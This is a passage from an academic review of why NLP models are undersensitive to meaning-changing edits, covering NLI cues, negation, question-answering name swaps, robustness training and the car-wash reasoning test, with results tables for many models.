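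The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same few hundred items. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so they may have kept more useful words after the function words were removed. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and each task used only one prompt. The researchers advise caution about the absolute figures.

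Removing the known cues also closed only part of the gap with ANLI. The models kept 37% to 57% on the cue-free items, compared with 14% to 38% on ANLI. The new items are much easier than ANLI, which may explain some of the difference, but they may also contain cues that the instructions didn't rule out. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, report that hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored 86% to 96% on three language models' versions of SNLI, compared with 72% on the original. A classifier trained on the original's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's version, so people and language models seem to share some habits in writing hypotheses.

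High retention doesn't always come from cues. The researchers tested six models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that pairs each question with passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Yet without the evidence, the five models that the researchers also tested on MNLI kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had learned the biomedical facts in pretraining. On MNLI without the premise, the same models kept 26% to 51%.

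Removing function words also didn't cause the sharp drop on BioASQ that it did on MNLI. With only nouns and verbs left in the evidence, these models kept 83% to 96% on BioASQ, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. This supports the view that MNLI's cues lie largely in its function words, but it also means we can't infer a shortcut from retention alone.

### Why surviving a deletion proves less

A model that gives the same answer after nouns are removed hasn't necessarily ignored a change of meaning. Suppose the premise is "The museum opened" and the hypothesis is "The museum did not open". Without nouns, they become "The opened" and "The did not open". A careful reader might still answer "contradiction", which would count as a success when measuring retention. The word "not" is a cue in MNLI, but here it is also good evidence of a contradiction.

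To test whether a model relies only on "not", we could change the premise to "The museum stayed closed". The hypothesis would then follow, so a model that still answers "contradiction" is clearly wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not make such edits, so their results don't measure undersensitivity directly.

The models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, about twice the hypothesis-only classifier's score. When they could see the whole input, they could evidently draw the right conclusion without the known cues. An edit that leaves a cue in place is harder because the cue now points to the wrong answer.

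### Changing the premise and leaving the cue

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI. They chose items that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple classifier based on short word sequences had labelled correctly, since these items were likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

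In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. They agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

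There were 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave the new correct label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average was 73%. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer every time and got nearly all of these items wrong. The simple word-sequence classifier, which saw both sentences, scored only 16%, so the edits had not just replaced one obvious cue with another.

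RoBERTa did worst when a neutral hypothesis became an entailed one. This fits the cue explanation, since neutral hypotheses often contain telltale details, such as a purpose, and these remained when the premise was edited. But contradictions have strong cues too, and RoBERTa correctly changed its label to entailment for 90% of the contradictions that became entailments. Neutral hypotheses may be harder to turn into clear entailments, because the new premise has to support every added detail.

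The researchers also tested RoBERTa on a related task with only two labels. The model reads a premise, a hypothesis that might be true and a further sentence, and decides whether the last makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In one item, a concert audience is sitting in the dark, and the further sentence mentions blackout curtains. This weakens the hypothesis that the concert is at night, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is during the day. RoBERTa was right on 75% to 76% of 300 such edits. Because each edit reverses the correct label and there are only two, RoBERTa gave the outdated answer in every error, or about a quarter of the time.

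In a small cluster of these errors, RoBERTa predicted the correct label with very high confidence before the edit and the same label with very high confidence afterwards. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute these cases to strong cues that outweighed the edited text. They conclude that a successful hypothesis-only classifier is a warning that other models might ignore the premise, but not proof that they do.

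Elazar and colleagues found a similar rate for RoBERTa when they randomly replaced half the input. On MNLI, RoBERTa-base kept its prediction 27% of the time. Across all the fine-tuned models, the rate ranged from 18% to 53%. These errors favour the cue explanation over low sensitivity, because the models kept their answers even though half the input had changed.

They also compared the strength of a dataset's cues with how often models kept their predictions after the replacement. On datasets where a model that saw only half of the input beat the most common label by less than 10 percentage points, models trained on the full input nearly always changed their predictions. Strong cues were a less reliable predictor. Models trained on MNLI often kept their predictions, but those trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3% of the time, although a question-only model could do very well on that dataset.

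Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on overlap between the question and the passage would pass their test, because a random replacement removes nearly all of the overlap. Welbl and colleagues' name swaps leave most of it intact, so predicting BERT's errors on SQuAD requires a cue that links the question to the passage. A classifier given only the question can't find such a cue.

### Which cues a model uses

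We can't infer from a cue's strength in the data whether a given model has learned it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose patterns in MNLI and kept ten that were reliably associated with a label. They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, which succeeded in 94 of the 100 cases they checked. They concluded that a model used a pattern if removing it reliably lowered the model's probability for the associated label.

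BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Both relied on word overlap and on negation in the hypothesis. Removing an overlap of more than two words cut the probability of entailment by an average of 15 percentage points, and removing negation cut the probability of contradiction by about 8. Both models had trained on the same data, but RoBERTa was almost unaffected by three contradiction patterns that BERT used.

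The pattern most strongly associated with its label did not pass the test for either model. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained a word such as "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained one such as "never" or "no". The pattern may have failed only because it was too rare to test well, since it occurred in 1% of contradictions. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation.

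These edits preserve the correct answer, so the test measures oversensitivity to the cue, not whether the model would ignore a change elsewhere. The average shifts are also modest, which may explain how RoBERTa could use a cue and still respond to most of Srikanth and Rudinger's edits.

### Cues that a model should use

Some cues are also part of the meaning. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these from irrelevant cues using two probabilities. For a feature w and a label y,

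PN = P(replacing w changes the label | w is present and the label is y)

PS = P(adding w makes the label y | w is absent and the label is not y).

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) describe how a feature affects the correct label, not a model's prediction. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and PS, because changing it rarely changes whether the review is positive. Negation has a high PN for contradiction. If the premise is that a sum compounds over time and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", removing "not" removes the contradiction. Negation has a low PS because adding "not" to a random hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction.

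A model should ignore the director's name, but it has to take "not" into account. Its mistake would be to use "not" while neglecting the words that determine what the negation means. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes the assumption behind *Competency Problems*, that no single word should carry information about the label, from the idea that changing a word should not affect the prediction. Neither property is a suitable goal for "not".

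Joshi and colleagues show how much the surrounding words matter by testing one cue, word overlap. They fine-tuned models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS and on ordinary MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise.

| Model | Correct on HANS non-entailments | Correct on high-overlap MNLI non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

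The cue was present in both tests, but RoBERTa got 44% of the HANS items wrong and only 6% of the MNLI items. HANS requires a model to understand constructions such as passives, which rarely decide the answer in MNLI. The models had apparently learned some of the ways a hypothesis with high overlap can fail to follow from the premise, but not others.

Only a weaker form of the cue explanation fits these results. A cue makes one answer more likely, but an edit elsewhere can still change the answer if the model has learned how the edited words combine with the cue. To predict whether an edit will change the answer, we need to know how often the training data contained that combination, as well as how strongly the cue correlated with the label.

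Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a cue hurts performance when it doesn't predict the label. They trained RoBERTa only on MNLI items with high overlap, with the three labels equally common. It did badly on items with low overlap, especially entailments. Since overlap didn't predict the label in training, the researchers attribute the drop to the different knowledge that the two groups require. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap ones may need facts about the world. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, performance was about the same with and without it.

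Erasing information about overlap from RoBERTa's internal vectors also made it much less accurate on high-overlap items that were not entailments, while erasing the exclamation marks had little effect. The model seems to need overlap to work out the exceptions to the overlap rule. So if a cue is also part of the meaning, a gap between items with and without it is weak evidence of a shortcut. Measuring how necessary a cue is can be expensive, because people have to label the edited examples.

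### When one "not" changes the answer

Negation is a good test of the explanations because one small word can reverse the answer. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) starts from pairs such as "The cowboy fell off a horse" and "The cowboy fell off a racehorse". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, since the horse might not be a racehorse. If we negate both sentences, the second does follow, because a cowboy who didn't fall off any horse can't have fallen off a racehorse.

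A DeBERTa model, an encoder similar to BERT, was fine-tuned on MNLI and two other datasets. It was right on 82% of the sentence pairs without negation but only 5% of those with one negation that affected the answer. It did well when a negation was irrelevant, as in a clause saying that a cowboy was not very old, and scored 91% when two negations cancelled out. A rule that ignored negation would produce a similar pattern of results.

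DeBERTa was right on far fewer than half of the negated hypotheses because it usually gave the answer that would have been correct without the negation. The well-known cue linking "not" to contradiction can't explain this. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained "not" would be right about half the time, because half of the negated hypotheses do not follow from their premises.

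Low sensitivity correctly predicts that a model will overlook a small change such as an added negation, but so does the training data. She et al. cite an analysis of common benchmarks which found that they contain too little negation and that it often doesn't affect the label. Schlegel et al. reported something similar for words such as "almost" in reading comprehension. Training on such data does little to teach a model what negation does.

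An experiment with further training somewhat supports the data explanation. When She and colleagues added a dataset in which a single negation always reversed the relationship, DeBERTa's score on these items rose from 5% to 100%, but its score on pairs with two relevant negations fell from 91% to 8.9%. It had learned that a negation reverses the answer, but not that a second one reverses it back. One could have predicted this failure by inspecting the added data, which contained no double negations.

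After training on examples of every type, DeBERTa scored 100% throughout. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) also reports that encoders trained directly on this kind of data exceed 99% on several of the tests. A preference for insensitive functions may slow a model's learning of negation, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

Current models still ignore many negations. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted words such as "not" and "never" into questions from six benchmarks, including some about images. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the edited one 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the edited questions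 are odd, and a model may sometimes treat the negation as a mistake, but "Madrid" is still a wrong answer to the question as written.

Yoon and colleagues found two signs that a model would ignore the negation, one of which was high confidence in the original answer. Welbl and colleagues found the reverse for confidence, perhaps because they used a stricter criterion for a successful edit.

The other sign was that the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions. If a model tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not the capital of a given country, it is especially likely to do so when the country is France.

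Both signs fit what the researchers found inside the models. Negation weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same kind, such as another city. When Yoon and colleagues removed the typical effect of negation from one model's internal vectors, it returned to its original answer in up to 49% of the cases it had answered correctly. The models therefore did process the "not", but they repeated the original answer when the effect of the negation was too weak to change it. Similarly, the image networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied could recognise a bird but still classified it by the background.

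A model's confidence and favourite answers are also easier to measure than cues in its training data. Researchers can estimate both by questioning the model, but they can't count the cues in the data used to train GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Both predict which answers will stay the same after a negation, but they have yet to be tested on other kinds of edit, such as swapped names.

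## Does removing the suspected cause restore sensitivity?

Removing a suspected cause usually makes models more sensitive, but rarely as sensitive as they should be. A fix can also work even if it targets the wrong cause. For example, training BERT on questions with swapped names might make it sensitive to those swaps, whatever had made it insensitive before. The success of spectral decoupling doesn't identify the cause either, because two rival theories both explain it. The most informative experiments change the suspected cause and as little else as possible.

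### Passages with one possible answer

To measure how much a shortcut harms a model, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on data that Lewis and Fan had put together in 2019. It consisted of SQuAD questions about people, dates and numbers, and each training passage contained only one answer of the right type. A model could therefore answer from words such as "How many" without using the rest of the question. The test passages contained several candidates, so the model needed the rest of the question to choose between them.

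Next, they added training questions with swapped names and labelled them as having no answer, which made picking the only number in the passage the wrong response. As a control, they shuffled the original training and test questions together so that both sets had the same mixture of passages. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

| Answer type | Biased training | Biased training plus swapped names | No bias |
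|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Adding the swapped names closed between 23% and 34% of the gap. The gap probably overstates the harm, because the shuffled test set included some passages with only one candidate, which are easier. The improvement for people nearly disappeared when Welbl and colleagues used all of Lewis and Fan's original test set instead of holding some of it back for tuning. The score for people then rose only from 72.5% to 72.8%, although the score for numbers still rose from 54.5% to 64.5%.

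This is good evidence that BERT learns to neglect the question when its training data allow it. It doesn't show why, because all three explanations predict the same result. Picking the only number works, leaves little error from which to learn anything else, and is simpler than reading the question. The recovery may have been partial because the swapped names addressed only part of the cause, or because there were too few of them, since the share of anti-shortcut examples that a model needs varies so much from cue to cue.

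### Training on swapped names

Welbl and colleagues also tried to cure the undersensitivity of models trained on ordinary data. In data augmentation, they swapped names at random. In adversarial training, they searched for swaps that fooled the model as it was learning. Both methods labelled the edited questions as unanswerable and minimised

loss = loss on original questions + λ × loss on edited questions,

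with λ = 0.25 for SQuAD 2.0. They repeated the experiment on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles that also includes unanswerable ones. All figures in the table are percentages, and the attack rates are for the largest search.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions open to attack | 54.7 | 18.9 | 28.3 |
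| | F1, answerable questions | 77.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | 76.0 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| NewsQA | Questions open to attack | 37.3 | 20.8 | 29.1 |
| | F1, answerable questions | 53.1 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | 61.6 | 62.1 | 67.1 |

When the attack on SQuAD 2.0 used names that had not appeared as replacements in training, it succeeded on 51.7% of questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training. The models therefore hadn't merely memorised the names. Augmentation, which swaps names at random, generally worked better than adversarial training, which chooses swaps to fool the model, perhaps because adversarial training overfitted to its own attacks.

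On SQuAD 2.0, augmentation made BERT worse at answerable questions and better at unanswerable ones, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to reply "no answer". This can't be the whole explanation. A successful attack has to raise the probability of the original answer, so to resist it, a model has to treat the edited question differently from the original rather than favour "no answer" on both. On NewsQA, augmentation nearly halved the attack rate without lowering F1 on answerable questions.

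Augmentation also helped on tests where every question has an answer, so replying "no answer" is always wrong. It helped in the biased-training experiment, and it raised F1 from 66.0% to 70.3% on Jia and Liang's set of passages with distracting sentences.

However, the models may have learned a new shortcut. The replacement names came from a large collection, so most would not have appeared in the passage, and a model could learn to reply "no answer" whenever the question contains a name that the passage lacks. That rule would also work for the new names, and it would sometimes lead the model to reject an answerable question that used a different form of a name. One could test for it by asking BERT what St. Augustine was renamed to after the Spanish attack. The passage about Fort Caroline mentions St. Augustine as the settlement that launched the attack, so only a model that had learned more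 than this rule should reply "no answer".

Another approach is to train on questions edited so that their answers change. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) started with a question such as who captains the Richmond Football Club. They retrieved passages that almost answered it, then had a language model write questions that those passages did answer, such as who captained the club's women's team. For each original question, they kept the new question with the fewest changed words.

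Adding 90,000 of these questions to the training data raised the share of exactly correct answers on BioASQ from 35.9% to 42.9%, and slightly lowered it on the dataset used for training, from 70.9% to 70.2%. Paranjape and colleagues also report that the models became significantly more robust to small edits. The amount of added data doesn't explain the BioASQ gain, because adding the same number of generated questions about random passages lowered the score to 32.6%, and adding generated questions about the original passages lowered it to 30.6%.

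That last figure is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the cue explanation. Training on several questions about one passage, each with its own answer, should force a model to use the question, but poor generated questions may have cancelled out the benefit. The more successful method changed both the passage and the question, so its success doesn't show that the model made better use of the question.

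### When robustness training is the cause

Training meant to stop oversensitivity can produce undersensitivity. Robustness training teaches a model to keep its answer after small changes to the input, on the assumption that such changes don't alter the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) notes that a classifier that gave every input the same answer would be perfectly robust in this sense.

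The problem lies in how researchers measure the size of a change. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an input x that alters its correct answer. If a model keeps its answer for every change up to some larger size ε, then there is an x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, o(x′) ≠ o(x) and f(x′) = f(x).

The model is then undersensitive by construction. A smaller ε avoids this, but may leave the model oversensitive to larger, harmless changes. A measure of distance that always ranked harmless changes as smaller than harmful ones would avoid both problems. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify an input by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

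They tested this on handwritten digits, altering a few pixels so that people read a different digit, such as a 5 instead of a 3. On one set of altered images, an ordinary network agreed with people's new labels 80% of the time, while five kinds of robust network agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. Agreement fell as they trained networks to be more robust.

One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 images by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy as keeping the original label, even where people no longer accepted that label.

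In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off in language. They call oversensitivity "fickleness" and undersensitivity "obstinacy". In one of their examples, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is about employers continuing to operate motor vehicles. BERT predicted entailment with 99.3% confidence, and with 99.5% confidence after "employers" became "employee".

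Models were trained with SAFER, a method that repeatedly replaces random words with near-synonyms and keeps the label unchanged. They were then tested with two attacks, one searching for synonyms that changed a model's answer and the other for a single antonym that left the answer unchanged. The table gives each attack's success rate on MNLI in per cent.

| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
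|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| | Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | SAFER | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | Balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made both models less oversensitive and more undersensitive. This is better evidence about causes than a successful remedy would be, because the researchers introduced the suspected cause and undersensitivity increased. But SAFER raised undersensitivity by only 6 to 11 percentage points, from a rate already above 55%. This training also can't explain the San Mateo error, because BERT hadn't received it.

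Not every kind of robustness training has this effect. A more conventional method, which trains on successful synonym attacks, cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 21.7% but left that of antonym attacks nearly unchanged at 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found no significant trade-off on MNLI but did find one on a dataset of duplicate questions.

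One possible reason is that SAFER chose its synonyms by the closeness of their word vectors, so some of them may have been opposites, like "good" and "bad". In that case, the method was directly training models to ignore changes in meaning. This would affect antonyms more than negations, which matches the result on MNLI, but it doesn't explain the result on duplicate questions.

The balanced method in the table is Chen and colleagues' remedy. It adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the distances between a model's internal representations. If d is the distance between two representations, x_s is the input with synonyms substituted and x_a is the input with an antonym, the added loss is

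max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

The loss falls to zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items hardly changed, but the models remained more vulnerable to synonyms than after SAFER.

The added loss trains the model to represent the two inputs differently, without using the correct label of the antonym version. It still changed many of the model's answers, which supports the idea that poorly arranged distances contribute to the fault. But training used the same kind of antonym swap as the test, and the test counted any changed answer as a success. On MNLI, which has three labels, the new answer could also be wrong.

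### Pretraining on hidden words

BERT's pretraining may already give it some protection against lexical cues. Suppose that a minority group's name is a cue to hateful comments, much as in CivilComments. A model trained to predict hidden words can estimate from the rest of a comment how likely the name is to appear. This estimate also predicts the label, and it depends only on the context. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that a fine-tuned model can therefore rely on the context instead of the name.

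Let X₁ be the cue, X₂ the rest of the text and Y the label, and let Π = P(X₁ | X₂) be the prediction of the cue from the rest. If this prediction is perfect and X₂ determines the label, then

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y).

Π contains all the information the context gives about the cue, so the cue and the context are independent given Π. Since the label depends only on the context, the cue gives no further information about the label once Π is known. Chiang also shows that a linear classifier can learn from Π about as quickly as from the cue, so a bias towards simple features need not favour the cue.

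The assumption that the context determines the label is reasonable for the name of a group, but unreasonable for the word "not", which can reverse the answer on its own. Chiang also acknowledges that in practice a fine-tuned model sees the whole text, including the cue, and never receives Π as a separate input.

The experiments come close to an ideal causal test. Chiang pretrained models on the text of each task before fine-tuning them, and varied which words the pretraining could hide. In one condition it never hid the cue words, and in a control it never hid the same number of randomly chosen words. Any difference between the two should come from whether the model was pretrained to predict the cues.

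In the hate speech task, models without pretraining wrongly flagged 46.3% of harmless comments that mentioned minority groups. The rate was 32.5% when pretraining never hid the cues and 25.7% in the control. A second task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. On sentences with unfamiliar names, F1 was 38.7% without pretraining, 53.2% when pretraining never hid the names and 56.5% in the control.

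Practice at predicting the cues therefore helped, as expected under the theory, but it accounts for only about a third of pretraining's benefit on hate speech and a fifth on names.

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports pretraining models on sentences with scrambled word order and concludes that masked language modeling works largely because models learn complex statistics about which words occur together. Such statistics could make a model less dependent on any one word and still leave it insensitive to word order. This would fit BERT's failure on the subject–object swaps in HANS despite its pretraining.

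Other gaps in pretraining may also contribute to undersensitivity. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) argues that models are insensitive to negation because pretraining teaches them too little about how a negation affects the surrounding text, and it introduces two extra pretraining tasks to teach this. Using both tasks together did not always improve performance, so more training on negation does not reliably restore sensitivity.

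### Cancelling a cue at test time

Cancelling a cue's influence should restore the right answer if the model has learned about the rest of the input but gives the cue too much weight, whereas a model that never learned about the rest will be left guessing. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can help separate these cases because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

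In one task, six open-weight models had to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution ended with a user saying that it was correct, that it was incorrect or that they were unsure. In the training data, the user said "incorrect" for 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The test reversed this pattern. In the other task, the models had to tell lawyers' biographies from paralegals', with gender as the shortcut.

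The method makes a copy of the input for each possible value s of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(xₛ),

where xₛ is the copy with the shortcut set to s, M(xₛ) is the model's prediction for that copy and the weights wₛ add up to 1. For the maths task, the copies differ only in the opinion. For the biographies, another language model rewrites names and pronouns.

The table shows average AUC on the reversed tests, where 0.5 is chance level and a score near 0 means the model ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. "Balanced training" refers to models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was useless.

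| Fine-tuned to predict | Task | No correction | Equal weights | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and answer | Maths | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Answer only | Maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Cancelling the cue took the models from almost always wrong to well above chance, and in the last row the recovery was complete. The models had clearly learned something about the content, but the shortcut had outweighed it, as in the image networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied.

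The exception is the maths task with answer-only training, where the corrected models still scored well below those with balanced training. Here the shortcut seems to have prevented some learning, as gradient starvation predicts. When Matton and colleagues used a weaker shortcut (75% instead of 95%), the corrected score was 0.796 and the gap disappeared. This also fits the theory, in which severe starvation occurs only when a cue is almost always right. On the occupation task, however, the corrected score was lower with the weaker shortcut (0.886) than with the stronger one (0.945). The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so some of these differences may be noise.

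The maths models followed the user's opinion even without fine-tuning. Their AUC was 0.113 on the reversed test and 0.609 after correction with equal weights.

Equal weights are not ideal, however. Matton and colleagues proved that the best weight for each copy is

wₛ* = P(S = s | content),

the probability in the training data that an input with this content has shortcut value s. Because these weights depend on the training data, they cannot in general be worked out from the trained model and unlabelled test inputs.

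A model's predictions for women and for men don't determine what it should predict when the gender is unknown. Suppose a model gives a biography a 90% chance of being a paralegal's if the subject is a woman and 50% if the subject is a man. If women made up 75% of the paralegals and 25% of the lawyers in the training data, the correct probability without knowing the gender is 75%. If they made up 90% of the paralegals and 50% of the lawyers, it is 83%, even though the model's two predictions are the same. Averaging those predictions equally would give 70%, which is wrong in both cases.

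Under the paper's assumptions, fixed weights still rank the inputs as well as possible. The paper assumes that the shortcut adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction, so averaging over the shortcut's values changes the probabilities but not their ranking. The ideal weights can be recovered if the language model also gives accurate probabilities for the text. Weights estimated this way raised AUC on maths from 0.700 to 0.745 for models trained on both text and answers, but lowered AUC on occupation from 0.945 to 0.814 for models trained only on answers. Matton and colleagues therefore use three checks on unlabelled data to decide when to trust the estimated weights.

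The method's success shows that the shortcut was overriding the content, but the researchers had planted that shortcut and knew all its values. The method also requires a cue that can change without affecting the correct answer. A user's opinion is such a cue, but the word "renamed" in the Fort Caroline question is not, because replacing it with "rebuilt" would make it a different question.

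## Do the explanations hold for models never trained on the task?

The cue explanation holds only in part for general-purpose models. One prominent feature of a question can still outweigh the rest, but researchers can't find that feature by counting words in a task's training data. They could spot "sleeping" and "nobody" as cues in SNLI because every example had a label. A chatbot that advises someone whether to walk or drive learned to do so from a huge mixture of text, most of it about other things.

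A model could fail to change its answer when it should for three other reasons. It may have learned an association in pretraining, such as the one between short distances and walking. It may remember a famous problem and its solution. Or later training may have given it a habit, such as choosing the cautious option. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning favoured features that were easy to extract, which suggests one way such habits could form. Memory and shortcuts can produce the same errors, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new items to distinguish the two causes.

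### Walking to the car wash

The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread on social media in February 2026, after four chatbots all recommended walking. When the company Opper AI asked 53 models the question, only five answered correctly every time.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred each answer, using the score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

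A positive score favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and to drive if it is far.

If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97 for every model. The need for the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, δ:

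s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the models.

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee (a score of 8.4) and 130 to 1 for the car wash (a score of 4.9). It began to favour driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash, so replacing the coffee shop with a car wash would change its answer only between those distances. At shorter distances, the edit also changes the correct answer, but the model would still favour walking.

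GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that recommended driving to the car wash 100 metres away. Its score also fell with distance, but it only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. Someone who asked only the original question might have concluded that this model reasoned differently from the others.

These results fit reliance on a cue better than a general preference for insensitive functions. The models responded strongly to distance, which should not have affected their answer about the car wash, and too weakly to the purpose of the trip. This resembles the logistic regression example, in which each word adds its weight to the score regardless of the other words. To answer correctly, a model needs the purpose of the trip to cancel the effect of distance rather than just count against it. If distance alone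 usually settled such questions in the training text, gradient starvation could have kept the models from learning to give the purpose enough weight, but Li and colleagues did not study training.

Models can still follow a constraint if it is strong enough. In another test, they had to choose between a suitable business and a cheaper one that could not provide the service. Price affected the models' scores whether or not the cheaper business was suitable, but five of the six models chose correctly at every price.

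Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 prompts with various misleading cues and unstated constraints. The models were right 61.5% of the time on average when an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, and 82% to 93% of the time for the other four kinds of constraint. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one, which fits the additive pattern.

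Li and colleagues claim only to describe how the models behave, not what they compute internally. Two models could produce the same curves in different ways. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows what an internal test can add, although it studied oversensitivity. Changing an irrelevant floor area in a physics problem from 10 to 80 square metres cut the probability that a small Qwen model assigned to the correct answer by almost two-thirds. On 20 sets of problems that exposed this kind of weakness, switching off four of the model's attention heads removed the effect.

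### The same answer to both questions

A model can also apply a constraint that is no longer there. Li and colleagues test for this with 100 minimal pairs, such as the couch and the lamp. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on each answer. In the table, p_A is how often a model chose the action the constraint requires when the constraint applied, and p_R is how often it chose that action after an edit removed the constraint. Selectivity, S, is the difference between them. The last column is the number of pairs for which a model's most common answer was the same in both versions.

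| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Pairs with the same answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 33 |
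| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 58 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Every pair in the last column is a case of undersensitivity, whether the model stuck to the obvious choice or the cautious one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, and all 19 of its failures came from sticking to the cautious choice when the constraint no longer applied. Llama 4 Scout stuck to the cautious choice in 39 pairs and to the obvious one in 19.

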